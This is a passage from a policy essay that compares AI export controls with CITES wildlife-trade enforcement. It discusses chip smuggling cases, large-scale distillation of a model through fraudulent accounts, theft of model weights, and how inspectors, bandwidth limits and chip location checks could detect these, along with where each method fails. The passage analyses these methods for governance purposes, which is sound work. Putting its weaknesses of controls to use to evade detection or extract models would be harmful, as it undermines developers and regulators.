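Prosecutions confirm that the trade exists and show some of its methods. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips with falsified paperwork. A month earlier it had charged four people in Florida with sending chips to China, partly through a company registered as a real estate business that, according to the indictment, never sold any property. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that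 many of the servers went on to China and that dummy servers took their place during inspections. If that is true, the scheme resembles the reuse of monkey tags on a far larger scale, since in both cases an inspector sees an object in the right place and assumes it is the right object.

Court cases are weak evidence of the rate of smuggling because they include only people who were caught. The Texas case amounts to about 4% of the CNAS middle estimate by value. The New York allegations, if proved, would suggest that the estimate was not far too high.

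Mismatched records are at least as misleading for chips as for seahorses. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% of its products there. Big companies often pay through a Singapore office and have the goods delivered elsewhere, so the gap doesn't prove that chips were illegally diverted. To find out, an investigator would need the serial number and final address of each server, which sellers have but governments mostly don't collect.

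A buyer may not need to smuggle advanced chips to use them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in a Jakarta data centre, apparently within the rules of the time. An arrangement of that size would be well over the threshold in the November 2026 chip rule. Because that rule depends on who owns the customers, its obvious weak point is false statements about ownership.

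In September 2025, BIS tried to deal with shell companies directly by extending its blacklist to any firm at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Until then, a new subsidiary could escape the restrictions because it was not named on the list. Six weeks later, BIS suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The US government thus put another goal ahead of enforcement, as CITES importers had done when they needed monkeys and went easy on Cambodia.

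### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation doesn't require smuggled chips or stolen files. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks, so most of the accounts probably would not have stood out individually. Anthropic says it found the pattern by looking across accounts for shared payment details, coordinated timing and similar prompts. It also says MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

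Anthropic competes with all three companies and had been pressing for tighter export controls, and outsiders cannot examine its logs. Its evidence also shows more clearly that someone collected answers than what they did with them. A copied model has no equivalent of a stem scar or DNA to identify its origin. It may imitate the original's phrasing, but a developer could pick that up innocently because the web is full of Claude's writing. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the British cyber ranges in December, but this did not prove that Moonshot had copied anything, because a company with good engineers and enough chips might have reached that level on its own.

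An AI gate would have to treat distillation through linked accounts as a leak from transfers it had already approved. Every customer with online access receives a small share of the outputs needed for distillation, and the harm comes when one group secretly controls thousands of accounts and combines their outputs. The permit could require the developer to look for linked accounts and share what it finds with competitors, since a group that loses its accounts at one company can try the next.

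### Stolen weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study, Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways an attacker might steal them and define five levels of security. They judged that no company could yet reach the highest level, which would withstand attacks by the most capable states, and that getting there would take years and help from governments.

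No developer of a leading closed model appears to have confirmed such a theft, but some may have gone unnoticed. Stolen weights are harder to detect than a poached elephant, which leaves a carcass, because the owner still has the original and may never learn that there is a copy. Discovery can also be slow for other kinds of secrets. Google engineer Linwei Ding began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

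Model weights are large files, so limiting outgoing traffic can slow their theft. If the developer limits all traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights to one megabit a second, a 1.5-terabyte file takes 139 days to leave instead of 20 minutes. Customers' questions and answers are short pieces of text, so the limit may be tolerable, though a large service would need many servers with a separate limit on each. It would not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk. A finding body could make such a limit a condition of hosting the model abroad, and an inspector could test it, unlike a promise to keep the weights safe.

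### What inspectors could detect

Chips are the part of AI that an inspector can count. Suppose a data centre says it has 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 5% of them. An inspector who picks *n* at random finds at least one missing with a probability of about

1 − 0.95^n

which is 95% for 60 chips. Sixty is an afternoon's work. The inspector would have to make each chip prove its identity electronically, since a dummy server would pass a visual check. Weights offer no such check.

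| | Can an inspector count it? | Who is likely to notice a loss | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | The seller or an inspector, if they check | Partly, by seizing them or cutting off repairs and software |
| Online access | Accounts, yes, but not the people behind them | The developer, by comparing accounts | Future access only |
| Closed weights | No, only the copies that people declare | The developer, if the theft leaves traces | No |

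BIS is small for an agency that has to control machine tools and chemicals as well as chips. Its budget was $191 million in the 2025 financial year, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. Grunewald and Fist found that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which many of the smuggled chips seem to pass. One officer can visit a few dozen sites a year. More money would quickly help against chip smuggling, but not against distillation or stolen weights, because private companies hold the evidence for those.

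Chips could also report where they are. The usual proposal, which Brass and Aarne (2024) set out in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

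A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Guangzhou, which is more than 2,500 kilometres from Singapore. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a slow answer may just mean a bad connection. It fails if someone extracts the key. A chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no answer, so the rules would have to treat a long silence as a reason for a visit.

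The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. The White House's AI Action Plan that July recommended exploring such checks. Nvidia had opposed mandatory features, warning that a kill switch or back door would give hackers a way in, but in December 2025 it said it had built optional software that lets data centre operators see roughly where their chips are. An optional tool helps an honest operator find stolen chips but is no use against an operator who is helping to divert them.

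A location check also leaves the user unidentified. Every one of the 2,300 chips in Jakarta would have passed.

### Suspending a state that makes its own models

A CITES suspension works on a country that wants to sell. Other governments refuse its goods, and its exporters lose money and press their own government to fix the problem. This can happen quickly. In March 2023 CITES recommended that Parties stop all commercial trade in listed species with Mexico because its plan to protect the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise that drowns in illegal fishing nets, was inadequate. Mexico, whose exports include reptile leather and cacti, produced an acceptable plan within weeks, and the suspension ended. The better plan may not save any vaquitas, since only around ten were left.

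The sanction has less force against a country with little legal trade to lose. Guinea, for example, did not send delegates to the February 2025 meeting that renewed its suspension. The sanction also depends on the larger members. At that meeting the United States repeatedly asked the committee to postpone decisions on suspensions, including those for Guinea, Ecuador's sharks and West African rosewood, but the committee mostly went ahead without its support.

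For AI, enforcement would mostly have to rely on refusing to sell to offenders rather than refusing to buy from them. If the United States or China broke the rules, other governments could stop buying its models and chips, but many of them would hurt themselves first, and the offender could still use its own models as it liked. Withholding supplies is a better threat, because a state that rents all its computing abroad could lose it overnight. China is less vulnerable because it makes models close to the frontier and some of its own chips, though it still wants American chips badly enough to pay smugglers' prices. Cutting it off would slow its developers but also give them a strong reason to build what they can't buy. China could also retaliate, as it did in October 2025 with sweeping controls on rare earths, shortly before Washington agreed to the truce that shelved the ownership rule.

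The threat of suspension is strongest against states that could not build a dangerous model anyway, and it weakens against a near-frontier state with every year that state produces its own chips. It still has some value as a signal to companies, because most cloud providers in third countries would rather keep access to American chips than serve one suspended customer.

A treaty on transfers does not cover what a country does entirely within its own borders, as Japan's whaling shows. In 2018 the CITES Standing Committee found that Japan had broken the treaty by landing meat from sei whales its fleet caught on the high seas, which CITES counts as a form of trade. Japan stopped, but in 2019 it began commercial whaling in its own waters, including for sei whales. CITES did not apply because the meat never crossed a border. An AI gate would likewise not cover a government that trains a dangerous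 model at home and uses it from there.
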